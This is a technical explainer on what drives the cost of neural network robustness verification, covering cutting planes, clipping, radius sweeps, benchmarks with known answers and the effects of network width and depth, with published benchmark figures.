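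GCP-CROWN applies cuts from a mixed-integer solver during bound propagation. This works well on small networks, but on large ones the solver may not return any cuts before time runs out. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) obtained none for image classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters.

BICCOS derives cuts from subproblems that the verifier has already proved. If it has proved the case where neurons 1 and 2 are both off, then every remaining counterexample must satisfy q₁ + q₂ ≥ 1. That cut is useless in the same search tree, because every other branch already has one of the two neurons on. BICCOS therefore removes the splits that contributed least to the proof and tries to prove the subproblem again. If the proof still succeeds with only neuron 2 fixed off, the cut becomes q₂ = 1, and the verifier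 can treat neuron 2 as on in all other branches, including those where it has not split that neuron. BICCOS also grows several shallow trees before the main search, since a cut from one tree can close branches in another.

The table gives the average number of subproblems for the harder queries that needed branch and bound. The figures in brackets are the share of all test images proved. The time limit for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks was 200 seconds per image.

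| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 63,810 (45.5%) | 28,559 (48.5%) | 9,903 (49.0%) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 18,106 (47.5%) | 17,310 (49.0%) | 12,783 (54.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 1,566 (51.0%) | 18,271 (54.5%) | 10,060 (56.0%) |
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 3,145 (71.0%) | 5,469 (70.5%) | 2,858 (75.5%) |
| TinyImageNet | 907 (67.5%) | 809 (67.0%) | 874 (70.0%) |

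Even the largest average, 63,810 subproblems, is less than the 65,535 in a complete tree that splits on 15 neurons. If that network had only 100 unstable neurons, the bound would be 10³⁰ leaves.

In the third row, BICCOS averages more subproblems than β-CROWN, and Zhou, Brix and colleagues suggest that cuts may help less on this model. Selection could also explain the difference. If each average covers only the queries that the method proved, BICCOS's average includes hard queries that β-CROWN's average leaves out because β-CROWN failed to prove them.

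Running time also falls by a smaller proportion than the number of subproblems. On CNN-A-Adv for CIFAR-10, BICCOS needed less than a sixth as many subproblems as β-CROWN on the hard queries, but average time fell only from 5.2 to 4.3 seconds. Finding the cuts takes time, and the average probably includes easy images that needed little or no search.

### Conflict learning: NeuralSAT

Solvers for logic problems have long used a related technique, conflict-driven clause learning. When a combination of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver records a clause that forbids it. If all but one of those choices recur later, the clause forces the opposite of the last one, so the solver never explores the forbidden combination. NeuralSAT treats each ReLU's state as a true-or-false variable, learns clauses this way, and uses bounds on the network to detect contradictions.

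Zhou, Brix and colleagues describe how clause learning differs from BICCOS. A clause can rule out branches that contain its neurons, but a clause learner can't efficiently use it to tighten the bounds of subproblems that have not split on those neurons, whereas a cut can tighten them. The two approaches are compatible because every learned clause translates directly into a cut.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues report that NeuralSAT proved 138 ACAS Xu queries in a total of 1,317 seconds, while α,β-CROWN proved the same number in 281 seconds. These times are weak evidence about the effect of conflict learning, because NeuralSAT's time comes from the 2024 competition and the tools differ in start-up time, bounding method and splitting strategy.

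### Clip-and-Verify

A bounding pass that fails on a whole box may still prove part of it. Suppose two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the pass shows that the margin is at least x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. This bound has a minimum of −0.5 over the box, so the proof fails. But the bound is positive wherever x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, so only the remaining corner is left to verify. That corner fits inside a box with sides of 0.5, so the verifier can discard three quarters of the original area before splitting it.

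Clip-and-Verify calls this relaxed clipping. The number of operations per constraint is proportional to the number of inputs. Complete clipping also uses the constraint directly to tighten the bounds on selected hidden neurons, much as β-CROWN uses its splits. For one constraint, sorting the inputs gives the exact optimum without an LP solver. In a comparison with several constraints, a round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, against 2.47 seconds for a commercial LP solver that stopped after ten iterations. Both kinds of clipping also work with neuron splits, since each split implies a linear constraint on the inputs.

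The table gives totals over all proved queries in three benchmarks that use input splitting. The lsnc queries concern the stability of neural controllers, and nn4sys covers networks used in computer systems.

| Benchmark | Subproblems, no clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
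| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

A smaller search tree shortens the run only if N falls by a larger factor than t/p rises. On lsnc, complete clipping needed about one twelfth as many subproblems as relaxed clipping but cut the running time by only 14%, because each subproblem took almost 11 times as long. On nn4sys, it removed 7% of the subproblems and made the run 2.4 times as long.

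Clipping often helps on hard queries. In one task, the verifier had three days to prove that a controller for a two-dimensional quadrotor model was stable over a large range of states. It timed out without clipping, finished after 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems with relaxed clipping, and finished after 22 hours and 1.1 billion subproblems with complete clipping. For a larger range of states, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion subproblems.

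Clipping helped less on image classifiers. Adding it to BICCOS raised the number of proved queries from 121 to 131 on CIFAR-100, where at most 168 were provable, and from 138 to 144 on TinyImageNet, where at most 157 were.

### Why the trees stay so far below 2ᵏ

A verifier stops splitting a branch as soon as its bound is good enough. Stopping at level h removes up to 2ᵏ⁻ʰ leaves, so the number of subproblems depends mainly on how many splits a typical branch needs, which is often far fewer than k.

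In a simple model, the first pass gives a lower bound of −G on the margin, and every split raises the bound by δ in both subproblems. Every branch then closes after G/δ levels, so N is about 2^(G/δ + 1). This formula does not include the number of unstable neurons. If G/δ is 20, the search needs about 2 million subproblems. A bounding method that halves G reduces that to about 2,000, which is why verifiers can justify spending much more time on each bound.

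Tjeng and colleagues measured how much tighter neuron bounds reduce the search. Computing the bounds for all valid images instead of only those within ε of the input, with the rest of the method unchanged, raised the average number of nodes from 1.9 to 650 and the search time from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

The model's δ differs greatly between neurons. Many unstable neurons have small outgoing weights, or feed neurons that are off, and splitting them barely changes the margin. BICCOS offers some evidence for this. On CNN-A-Adv for CIFAR-10, its basic version found an average of 169 cuts per hard query, each from a proof that still worked after the verifier removed some of the splits. Splitting an important neuron can also make others stable, and in the hand-worked network, fixing the first ReLU made the second stable.

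The total work therefore depends heavily on the order of splitting. If the verifier first splits a neuron that has no effect on the margin, both subproblems are as hard as the original and the total work doubles. Ten such splits at the top of the tree multiply the work by 1,024. To avoid this, most verifiers estimate how much each candidate split would improve the bound before choosing one.

The model also gives a rough forecast of how long a query in progress will take. If the first bound is −2.0 and the worst open subproblem after five levels has reached −1.5, each level gains about 0.1 and the tree needs about 20 levels. At 14,000 subproblems per second, that takes two and a half minutes. The forecast is likely to be too low, because a good verifier splits the most useful neurons first and gains less from later ones.

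### ReluSplitter: the same function with more unstable neurons

The number of unstable neurons depends partly on how the network is written. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which some formerly stable neurons are unstable. Ladner and colleagues include a set of networks it produced among the 2026 competition's benchmarks.

A simple identity shows how such a rewrite is possible. For any number c,

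z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z).

Suppose a stable neuron passes on a value z between 1 and 3. Since z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), two ReLUs can replace it, each with an input between −1 and 1, so both are unstable. The network still computes the same function, so its smallest margin and its counterexamples don't change. But a bounding pass that was exact at this neuron now has to relax two ReLUs. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation allows the right-hand side to be anything from 1.5 to 2.5.

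Rewriting n neurons this way adds 2n unstable neurons, which multiplies the 2ᵏ bound by 4ⁿ. The number of on/off combinations that can occur grows by at most a factor of 2ⁿ, because whenever one ReLU of a pair is on, the other is off. A verifier that uses this fact needs one split per pair, or none where the lost precision does not affect the proof.

The competition allows three times the original time limit for the rewritten queries, which suggests the benchmark's designers expect them to take longer, but the limit doesn't measure the actual slowdown. The slowdown should vary with the verifier, since it depends on how much precision the bounding method loses on the new neurons and how many splits are needed to recover it. Counts of unstable neurons are therefore most useful for comparing queries on the same network, and can mislead when two networks compute similar functions in different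 ways.

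## How cost changes with the perturbation radius

For a fixed network and reference input, raising ε makes a query harder until the property becomes false. Beyond that point, the query usually becomes easy again because an attack can find a counterexample in seconds. The queries that take the most computation lie between the small radii that are easy to verify and the large radii that are easy to refute.

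### Easy, hard, easy

In the hand-worked network, the true smallest margin is 3 − 2ε. Once ε exceeds 1, an interval pass computes a lower bound of only 5 − 4ε, so the relaxation gap is 2ε − 2. The gap grows as the margin shrinks, and at ε = 1.25 both equal 0.5, so the lower bound is zero. One pass is therefore enough up to ε = 1.25, but the verifier has to split between there and 1.5, where the true margin reaches zero.

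Only the lower end of the hard band depends on the bounding method, because the upper end is the network's robustness radius. CROWN happens to be exact for this network, so it proves the property up to 1.5 and leaves no hard band. On larger networks a hard band usually remains, and its lower end is hard to predict. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that the relaxations they reviewed come with no advance guarantee of tightness, so nobody knows how tight a bound will be before computing it.

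The band can also extend slightly past the robustness radius. At ε = 1.51, counterexamples fill about 0.002% of the hand-worked network's input box, all in one corner. They fill 0.2% at ε = 1.6 and 12.5% at ε = 3. A gradient-based attack would go straight to the corner here, but on a larger network it can miss such a small region. The verifier then has to keep splitting until it finds a counterexample itself.

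### Counting unstable neurons

A neuron in the first layer receives z = w·x + b. If every input can change by up to ε, z can change by at most Sε in either direction, where S is the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. The neuron is therefore unstable exactly when |z| at the centre of the box is less than Sε.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons with S = 10, and their values of z at the centre follow a standard normal distribution. The expected share of unstable neurons is the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −10ε and 10ε. Radii for images are often multiples of 1/255, which is one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

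| ε | Sε | Unstable neurons | Maximum number of leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.039 | 31 | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 2/255 | 0.078 | 62 | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 8/255 | 0.314 | 246 | 10⁷⁴ |
| 0.1 | 1 | 683 | 10²⁰⁵ |
| 0.3 | 3 | 997 | 10³⁰⁰ |

At small radii, the number of unstable neurons is about 0.8 × Sε × 1,000, so it grows in proportion to ε. It levels off once most of the layer is unstable.

The total relaxation error grows faster than the number of unstable neurons. An unstable ReLU whose input ranges over c ± Sε has an error of (S²ε² − c²)/(2Sε) at its kink, by the formula given earlier for the upper line. The average of this error over centres c between −Sε and Sε is Sε/3. Doubling a small ε doubles both the number of unstable neurons and the average error at each, so the total error quadruples. The error usually grows even faster in deeper layers, because the input ranges there include errors from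 earlier layers.

### What this does to the search

These growth rates can be put into the simple search model from the previous section, in which every split raises the bound by a fixed amount. Let r* be the robustness radius. Suppose the margin falls linearly from 10 at ε = 0 to 0 at r*, the gap grows with ε² and reaches 20 at r*, and each split raises the bound by 0.5. The times are calculated at 14,000 subproblems per second.

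| ε as a share of r* | Margin | Gap | Levels of splitting | Subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | one pass |
| 60% | 4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 170 | 0.01 s |
| 70% | 3 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 25,000 | 2 s |
| 80% | 2 | 12.8 | 21.6 | 6.4 million | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 1 | 16.2 | 30.4 | 2.8 billion | 56 hours |
| 99% | 0.1 | 19.6 | 39 | 1.1 trillion | 2.5 years |

The numbers are invented, but any model in which the levels of splitting rise steadily with ε gives a curve of the same shape. A verifier can prove the property up to about 80% of r* in ten minutes and 89% in a day. Real searches may do worse near r*, since later splits usually tighten the bounds less.

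### An early sweep on binarised networks

A binarised network restricts its weights to −1, 0 and 1 and its hidden values to 0 and 1, so each verification query is a pure logic problem. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) adapted a logic solver to such networks and ran it at several radii with a 120-second limit. The results below are for two convolutional MNIST networks that they trained with ε = 0.1. PGD is the gradient-based attack from the bounding experiments above.

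| Network | ε | Mean solving time | Proved robust | Not broken by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 0.0004 s | 89.3% | 93.5% |
| Small | 0.2 | 0.0021 s | 66.5% | 86.2% |
| Small | 0.3 | 0.0713 s | 25.5% | 70.7% |
| Large | 0.1 | 0.0025 s | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Large | 0.2 | 0.0129 s | 75.4% | 92.6% |
| Large | 0.3 | 0.1269 s | 40.1% | 87.0% |

Tripling ε multiplied the solving time by about 180 on the small network and 50 on the large one. A few queries account for much of the mean. Queries timed out only at ε = 0.3, where 0.01% did so on each network. That is one image per network if the run covered all 10,000 test images. Counted as 120 seconds, that image adds 0.012 seconds to the mean, a sixth of the small network's figure.

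The last two columns show that a false property isn't always easy to refute. At ε = 0.3, PGD found no counterexample for 70.7% of the images on the small network, but only 25.5% of the images were robust, so the solver had to find the counterexamples for about 45%. Binarised networks are hard to attack with PGD because the gradient of a step function is zero almost everywhere, and the attack has to use a substitute.

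The perturbation radius had a much weaker effect on CIFAR-10. Raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 roughly doubled the small network's solving time, from 0.0013 to 0.0025 seconds, with no timeouts. Solving time also grew less with ε for networks trained for a larger ε.

These times are a poor guide to verification times for ReLU networks. The MNIST networks are binarised, and they also round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.61, so a black pixel still rounds to 0 after a change of 0.3. Most of an MNIST image is black, so most of the rounded input could not vary at any of the three radii.

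### A sweep on ReLU networks

In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 MNIST images at the same three radii. They used a server with four GPUs and set a limit of 120 seconds per image. The table covers two convolutional networks, with about 160,000 and 1.9 million parameters. Both were trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, with ε = 0.3. The times exclude refuted queries.

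| Parameters | ε | Proved | Stable neurons | Mean time | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 0.1 | 96.6% | 72.0% | 3.5 s | 97.6% |
| 160,000 | 0.2 | 89.5% | 34.8% | 14.1 s | 95.7% |
| 160,000 | 0.3 | 29.4% | 6.2% | 91.5 s | 93.1% |
| 1.9 million | 0.1 | 94.5% | 78.4% | 8.9 s | 98.0% |
| 1.9 million | 0.2 | 2.3% | 17.2% | 117.5 s | 96.1% |
| 1.9 million | 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 120.0 s | 92.2% |

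When ε doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, the share of images proved robust on the larger network fell from almost all to almost none. Accuracy under attack fell by less than two percentage points, so very few of those images had become easy to refute. Most had instead moved from the first easy regime into the hard one. The smaller network showed the same change at the next value of ε tested.

The share of unstable neurons grew faster with ε than the first-layer formula predicts. On the smaller network, 28% were unstable at ε = 0.1. With S chosen to match that figure, the formula predicts 53% at ε = 0.2 and 72% at ε = 0.3, but the measured shares were 65% and 94%, probably because errors accumulate in the deeper layers.

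Quick refutations at large radii can make average runtimes misleading. When refuted queries are included, the larger network's mean time falls from 111.8 seconds at ε = 0.2 to 108.4 at ε = 0.3, although α,β-CROWN proved even fewer queries at the larger radius. The mean fell because refuted queries finish quickly and their share rose from about 5% to about 10%, judging by the averages with and without them. A plot of mean runtime against ε should therefore show proved, refuted and undecided queries separately.

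### VeriStress-GT: queries with known answers

When a query in such a sweep times out, nobody knows whether the property was true, or how close ε was to the robustness radius. Troxell and colleagues avoid this problem with VeriStress-GT, a framework that builds each query so that its answer is known in advance. They used nine constructions to make 225 robust queries and ran five verifiers on them.

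One construction computes the robustness radius, r*, directly. For each rival class, a mixed-integer program finds the smallest change to the input that makes that class score as high as the correct one. The smallest of these changes over all rivals gives r*, and any query with ε below r* is robust. The 31 queries of this kind use networks with 50 inputs, five classes and two hidden layers of 5 to 100 neurons each, with ε between 0.5r* and 0.9999r*.

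Other constructions give networks that are robust at every radius but hard to bound. One uses pairs of neurons whose inputs are γ + v and γ − v, where γ > 0 and v depends on the network's input. The two inputs sum to 2γ, so the larger is never below γ. The network's margin is the minimum of these larger values over all pairs, so it never falls below the smallest γ. But both neurons become unstable as soon as Sε exceeds γ. A verifier that relaxes them separately then has to allow for both outputs being 0, which never happens. Here a larger ε makes the proof harder but never creates a counterexample, so the hard band has no upper end.

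A similar construction for convolutional networks subtracts one ReLU from another that has the same input but a larger bias. The difference is never negative, but bounding each ReLU separately allows negative values. In the "corner" construction, each rival class's score is a convex function of the inputs, so its maximum over the box lies at a corner. In contractive networks, every layer shrinks the perturbation by a fixed factor, and in constant networks, the first layers map the whole box to a single point. The remaining constructions use attention layers or polynomial activations.

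The table gives the number of queries proved, with the mean time in brackets. The time limit was 600 seconds, or 360 for the polynomial networks, and timeouts count as the full limit in the means. A dash means the tool did not support the network.

| Construction (queries) | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact radius (31) | 19 (242 s) | 27 (127 s) | 19 (99 s) | 19 (229 s) | 24 (136 s) |
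| Paired neurons (14) | 13 (70 s) | 6 (510 s) | 14 (21 s) | 2 (508 s) | – |
| Paired biases (46) | 36 (177 s) | 35 (236 s) | 36 (134 s) | 34 (168 s) | 31 (204 s) |
| Corner (22) | 19 (170 s) | 19 (161 s) | 19 (94 s) | 12 (274 s) | – |
| Contractive (50) | 50 (61 s) | 50 (232 s) | 50 (4 s) | 50 (8 s) | 50 (2 s) |
| Constant (5) | 5 (4 s) | 5 (5 s) | 5 (4 s) | 5 (6 s) | – |
| Softmax attention (17) | 17 (138 s) | 17 (140 s) | 17 (6 s) | – | – |
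| Linear attention (18) | 18 (96 s) | 18 (70 s) | – | – | – |
| Polynomial (22) | 16 (111 s) | 11 (140 s) | 0 (360 s) | – | – |

α,β-CROWN proved the most queries, 193, followed by NeuralSAT with 188 and PyRAT with 160. That ranking partly reflects which networks each tool supports. No tool was best throughout. NeuralSAT did best on the exact-radius queries but proved fewer than half of the paired-neuron ones, while PyRAT proved all of those. All the runs used a server with 32 CPU cores, which probably handicaps α,β-CROWN because its bounding method suits GPUs.

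The exact-radius row also suggests how sharply the cost rises. α,β-CROWN left 12 of the 31 queries undecided. If all 12 ran for the full 600 seconds, the 19 proofs took an average of about 17 seconds each. PyRAT also left 12 queries undecided, but its mean time is so low that at most five of them can have run to the limit. Its short average time therefore does not mean that it proves such properties faster.

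### Closer to the boundary

The polynomial networks allow a direct test of distance. Each has one hidden layer whose neurons raise their inputs to a power instead of applying a ReLU. The construction places the reference input 0.02 away from a point where two classes tie, so the robustness radius is at most 0.02. Troxell and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with ε just below 0.02, on five queries per setting with a 300-second limit.

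| ε | Share of 0.02 | Proved | Mean time, finished runs | Mean time, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0150 | 75% | 5 of 5 | 7.9 s | 7.9 s |
| 0.0190 | 95% | 4 of 5 | 6.6 s | 66.7 s |
| 0.0199 | 99.5% | 1 of 5 | 7.9 s | 249 s |

Only one proof finished at 99.5%, and it took as long as the average proof at 75%. The difficulty shows up only in the timeouts, so an average over finished runs would miss it. These networks have no ReLUs, so the hard regime also occurs without on/off combinations.

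Network size mattered much less here. With ε at 0.015, α,β-CROWN proved every query in under ten seconds, whether the network had 50 or 300 inputs and 50 or 500 hidden neurons. Raising the power had a greater effect, as all five queries succeeded at the 16th power but only two at the 22nd.

In a separate comparison with a 360-second limit, NeuralSAT took about 40 seconds on most queries with ε = 0.015 and timed out on every query closer to the boundary. α,β-CROWN still finished in 35 seconds at ε = 0.0198.

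Five queries per setting is a small sample. The answers for the polynomial networks are also less certain than the others, because Troxell and colleagues used a numerical search from 50 random starting points, rather than a proof, to decide whether the whole box avoids the decision boundary.

### False counterexamples and a false proof

Since all 225 queries are robust, every reported counterexample is wrong. Marabou reported five, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. Several verifiers made these errors at ε = 0.999r*, where only about 0.1% of the original margin remains if it shrinks roughly linearly as ε grows. A verifier that allows a small tolerance when checking counterexamples can then accept an input that doesn't violate the property.

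The known answers are also less reliable near r*, because mixed-integer solvers normally compute in floating point too. At 0.9999 of r*, an error of slightly more than 0.01% in the computed radius could make the known answer wrong.

Setting ε above r* exposed a more dangerous error. A network is not robust if any other class can outscore the correct one somewhere in the box, so a verifier must rule out every other class before reporting that the network is robust. One popular verifier, which Troxell and colleagues do not name, checked the classes in turn during a preliminary mixed-integer step but returned only the last result. It therefore reported that the network was robust if the last class could not outscore the correct one, even when an earlier class could. The developers have since fixed the bug.

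### Measuring difficulty before the search

Troxell and colleagues also propose a difficulty profile, five numbers that can be estimated without running a full verifier:

- the smallest margin found by sampling the box
- the relative interval gap, which is the sampled margin minus the interval lower bound, divided by the size of the sampled margin
- the share of unstable neurons
- the logarithm of the number of clearly different gradients found by sampling, which indicates how many linear pieces the margin has in the box
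- the effective gradient dimension, (Σ|gᵢ|)²/Σgᵢ² for a gradient g, which is 1 if the margin depends on a single input and m if it depends equally on m inputs

For the hand-worked network at ε = 1.4, thorough sampling would find a margin of 0.2. The interval lower bound on the margin is −0.6, so the relative gap is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Both neurons are unstable, there are two gradients, and the effective gradient dimension is 2.

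The relative gap closely follows the regimes. An interval pass succeeds exactly when the relative gap is below 1, provided the sampled margin equals the true margin and is positive. In the hand-worked network, the gap is 1 at ε = 1.25, 4 at 1.4 and 49 at 1.49, and it grows without limit as ε approaches 1.5.

Troxell and colleagues also computed the profile for two existing benchmarks. In a set of fully connected MNIST networks, the last 16 queries had relative gaps of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest. In a set of convolutional networks, seven queries were each proved by at most two of the five verifiers, and all seven had an effective gradient dimension above 1,000. The share of unstable neurons had little effect on timeouts when this dimension was small.

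They also tried parameter count and depth but dropped both, noting that parameter count does not separate easy large networks from hard small ones. The profile can't predict a runtime in seconds, but it can help explain a timeout and takes far less computation than a failed search.

### Finding a certified radius by bisection

It is often useful to know the largest ε for which a given verifier can complete the proof within a given time limit. This is the certified radius, and it is never larger than r*. Bisection finds it because the boxes are nested, so a proof at one ε covers every smaller ε and a counterexample at one ε refutes every larger one.

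The search keeps the largest ε proved so far and the smallest ε that was refuted or timed out. It tests their midpoint, replaces one of the two values with it and repeats. Each step halves the interval between them, so k steps shrink it by a factor of 2ᵏ. A timeout doesn't show whether the property is true, so if the upper value timed out, the interval bounds the largest ε the verifier can prove within its time limit, and r* may be larger.

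The example below uses the invented model from earlier, with r* = 0.05. It starts with radii between 0 and 0.12, limits each query to ten minutes, and assumes an attack at radius 0.06 succeeds within a second.

| Step | ε tested | Share of r* | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0600 | 120% | counterexample | 1 s |
| 2 | 0.0300 | 60% | proved | 0.01 s |
| 3 | 0.0450 | 90% | timeout | 600 s |
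| 4 | 0.0375 | 75% | proved | 26 s |
| 5 | 0.0413 | 83% | timeout | 600 s |
| 6 | 0.0394 | 79% | proved | 220 s |
| 7 | 0.0403 | 81% | timeout | 600 s |

The first two steps cut the interval to a quarter of its width in about a second. The other five take 34 minutes, because bisection keeps testing radii closer to the point where the verifier runs out of time. A proof just below that point takes nearly the full time limit, and an attempt just above it times out.

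Replacing the first few steps with bounding passes and attacks saves little time, because those steps were already fast. Avoiding timeouts saves more. In this model, a search can start at ε = 0.025, where one bounding pass is enough, and raise ε by 0.001 at a time until the first timeout. This certifies a radius of 0.040 and takes 21 minutes despite needing 17 queries, because only the last query times out.

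For small networks, Troxell and colleagues find r* without bisection, using a mixed-integer program that minimises the radius directly. For larger networks, the verification time depends largely on how precisely r* must be known. Raising the radius from 80% to 90% of r* multiplies the time by more than 400 in the model, and at 99.9% some verifiers report counterexamples that don't exist.

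## How cost changes with width and depth

Changing a network's size shifts the range of perturbation radii where verification is hard and changes how long each subproblem takes. Few published comparisons isolate these effects, because larger networks usually also differ in training and accuracy, and are often tested at a different radius.

### Three effects of size

The running time of a search is roughly N · t / p, and size acts on it in three ways.

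Doubling a network's width makes each CROWN bounding pass take eight times as long, so a fixed time limit allows three fewer levels of splitting. Doubling the depth makes each pass take four times as long, so the same limit allows two fewer levels.

A wider network has more neurons that can be unstable. If the share of unstable neurons stays the same, doubling the width doubles their number, k, and squares the maximum number of leaves in the search tree, 2ᵏ. Real searches stay far below that maximum, so the extra neurons matter mainly because each adds error to the bound.

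The relaxation gap widens as the network grows, and this usually matters most because it increases the number of levels of splitting needed. If the first bound falls short of zero by an amount that takes 20 levels to recover, a shortfall 15% larger takes 23. Each level doubles the number of subproblems, so the three extra levels increase the total computation as much as making every pass take eight times as long.

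Extra width can also make each split less useful. Suppose a layer doubles in width and its outgoing weights shrink by a factor of √2, which keeps the next layer's values about the same size. If all neurons matter equally, the total error grows by a factor of √2 while the error each split removes shrinks by the same factor, so the search needs about twice as many levels. In trained networks, a few neurons often matter much more than the rest, which reduces this effect.

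### Why depth usually loosens bounds more than width

The 256 × 256 matrix from the discussion of interval bounds, with entries of 1/16 or −1/16, shows the difference. There are two ways to double the number of neurons:

| Network | Neurons | True radius | Interval radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 256 | 512 | ε | 256ε |
| 2 layers of 512 | 1,024 | ε | 512ε |
| 4 layers of 256 | 1,024 | ε | 65,536ε |

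The wider network has weights of ±1/√512, which keeps the true radius at ε. For width n and depth L, the interval radius is ε multiplied by a growth factor of n^(L/2). Doubling the depth squares this factor, while doubling the width multiplies it by only 2^(L/2), which is still large in a deep network. CROWN's bounds also loosen with depth, but more slowly.

The argument depends on each layer widening the ranges, so it does not apply to the contractive networks of Troxell and colleagues. A convincing exception among ordinary trained networks would be a pair with the same ε, the same training, and similar neuron counts and true robustness, in which the deeper network is at least as easy to verify as the shallower one.

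Two competition reports allow a rough test, because the benchmark designers ran plain CROWN on image classifiers of several sizes. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes two CIFAR-10 residual networks, 2B and 4B, which have connections that skip over layers. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes four residual networks for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The last column divides the share of images that CROWN proved robust by the share that PGD failed to break.

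| Network | Layers | ReLUs | ε | Not broken by PGD | Proved by CROWN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 7 | 6,244 | 1/255 | 62.2% | 57.2% | 92% |
| 4B | 11 | 14,436 | 1/255 | 69.8% | 23.3% | 33% |
| 2B | 7 | 6,244 | 2/255 | 54.8% | 26.9% | 49% |
| 4B | 11 | 14,436 | 2/255 | 61.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 small | 11 | 55,460 | 1/255 | 37.9% | 20.1% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100 medium | 19 | 55,460 | 1/255 | 40.4% | 29.1% | 72% |
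| CIFAR-100 large | 21 | 286,820 | 1/255 | 39.3% | 29.9% | 76% |
| CIFAR-100 super | 21 | 68,836 | 1/255 | 38.8% | 27.5% | 71% |

The two CIFAR-10 networks follow the rule. Both were adversarially trained at ε = 2/255, and the deeper one withstands the attack more often, yet CROWN proves almost nothing about it at that radius. Even at 1/255, the deeper network has a lower ratio than the shallower one at 2/255. The deeper network also has more than twice as many ReLUs, so depth may not explain the whole drop.

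Among the CIFAR-100 networks, small and medium are nearly an exception. They have the same number of ReLUs and the same training recipe, but CROWN proves more on medium, which is deeper. The recipe gave 95% of the weight to a loss based on worst-case bounds, so training directly aimed to narrow the gap, and the medium network's extra parameters probably helped. The large network has about four times as many ReLUs as the super network but only a slightly higher ratio, so the number of ReLUs is a poor predictor here too.

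OVAL21, another benchmark in the two reports, includes a wide network and a deeper one with similar numbers of activations (6,244 and 6,756). Comparing them would show little of the effect of size, because the benchmark's designers deliberately made every query hard. They chose a separate ε for each image, between the radius where a bounding pass starts to fail and the one where an attack starts to succeed.

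### MNIST networks with two, four and six layers

The cleanest comparison of depths in the early competitions uses three fully connected MNIST classifiers, with two, four and six hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each. Each year the designers drew 15 correctly classified images at random and tested every network on each image at ε = 0.03 and 0.05, for a total of 90 queries. The time limit was two minutes for the two-layer network and five minutes for the others.

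Müller and colleagues do not label their per-query results by network, but the order of the results implies that the first 30 queries belong to the two-layer network. The time limits support this, since no tool took more than 120 seconds on any of those 30 queries, while several later runs did. The solved counts below cover both radii, and the times compare the same 15 images at ε = 0.03.

| Tool | Solved, 2 layers (of 30) | Solved, 4 and 6 layers (of 60) | Median time, 2 layers | Median time, 4 layers | Slowest solved, 2 layers | Slowest solved, 4 layers | Unsolved, 4 layers (of 15) |
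|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MN-BaB | 30 | 41 | 0.26 s | 0.26 s | 16 s | 131 s | 1 |
| VeriNet | 30 | 41 | 0.88 s | 0.92 s | 3 s | 14 s | 1 |
| Debona | 30 | 36 | 0.19 s | 1.5 s | 96 s | 263 s | 1 |
| Marabou | 30 | 30 | 4.5 s | 6.7 s | 13 s | 19 s | 2 |
| nnenum | 30 | 29 | 0.38 s | 2.5 s | 12 s | 50 s | 2 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 84 of the 90 queries, so it solved at least 54 of the 60 on the deeper networks.

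The two extra layers barely changed the time MN-BaB and VeriNet took on a typical query, but they made a few queries much slower. For example, MN-BaB took 4 seconds to verify one image on the two-layer network and 131 seconds on the four-layer one, a factor of 32. On the same image, the factor was 28 for nnenum, 21 for Debona and 15 for VeriNet, while Marabou went from 8 seconds to no answer. For these layer sizes, a CROWN pass takes about four times as many multiplications on the four-layer network as on the two-layer one. If the tools' own passes grow at a similar rate, the remaining factor of roughly 4 to 8 comes from a larger search.

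Smaller true margins probably do not explain the overall drop in solved queries. On the two-layer network, 11 of the 30 properties were false. On the deeper networks, the tools refuted 7 of 60, and at most 13 were false, counting every query that α,β-CROWN left open. The deeper networks were therefore robust on a larger share of these queries, but the tools still solved fewer of them. The high share of false properties also made the two-layer set easier.

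The 2021 competition used the same three networks, with a different draw of images:

| Tool | Solved in 2021 (of 90) | Solved in 2022 (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 70 | 84 |
| VeriNet | 60 | 71 |
| Debona | 59 | 66 |
| Marabou | 54 | 60 |
| nnenum | 47 | 59 |

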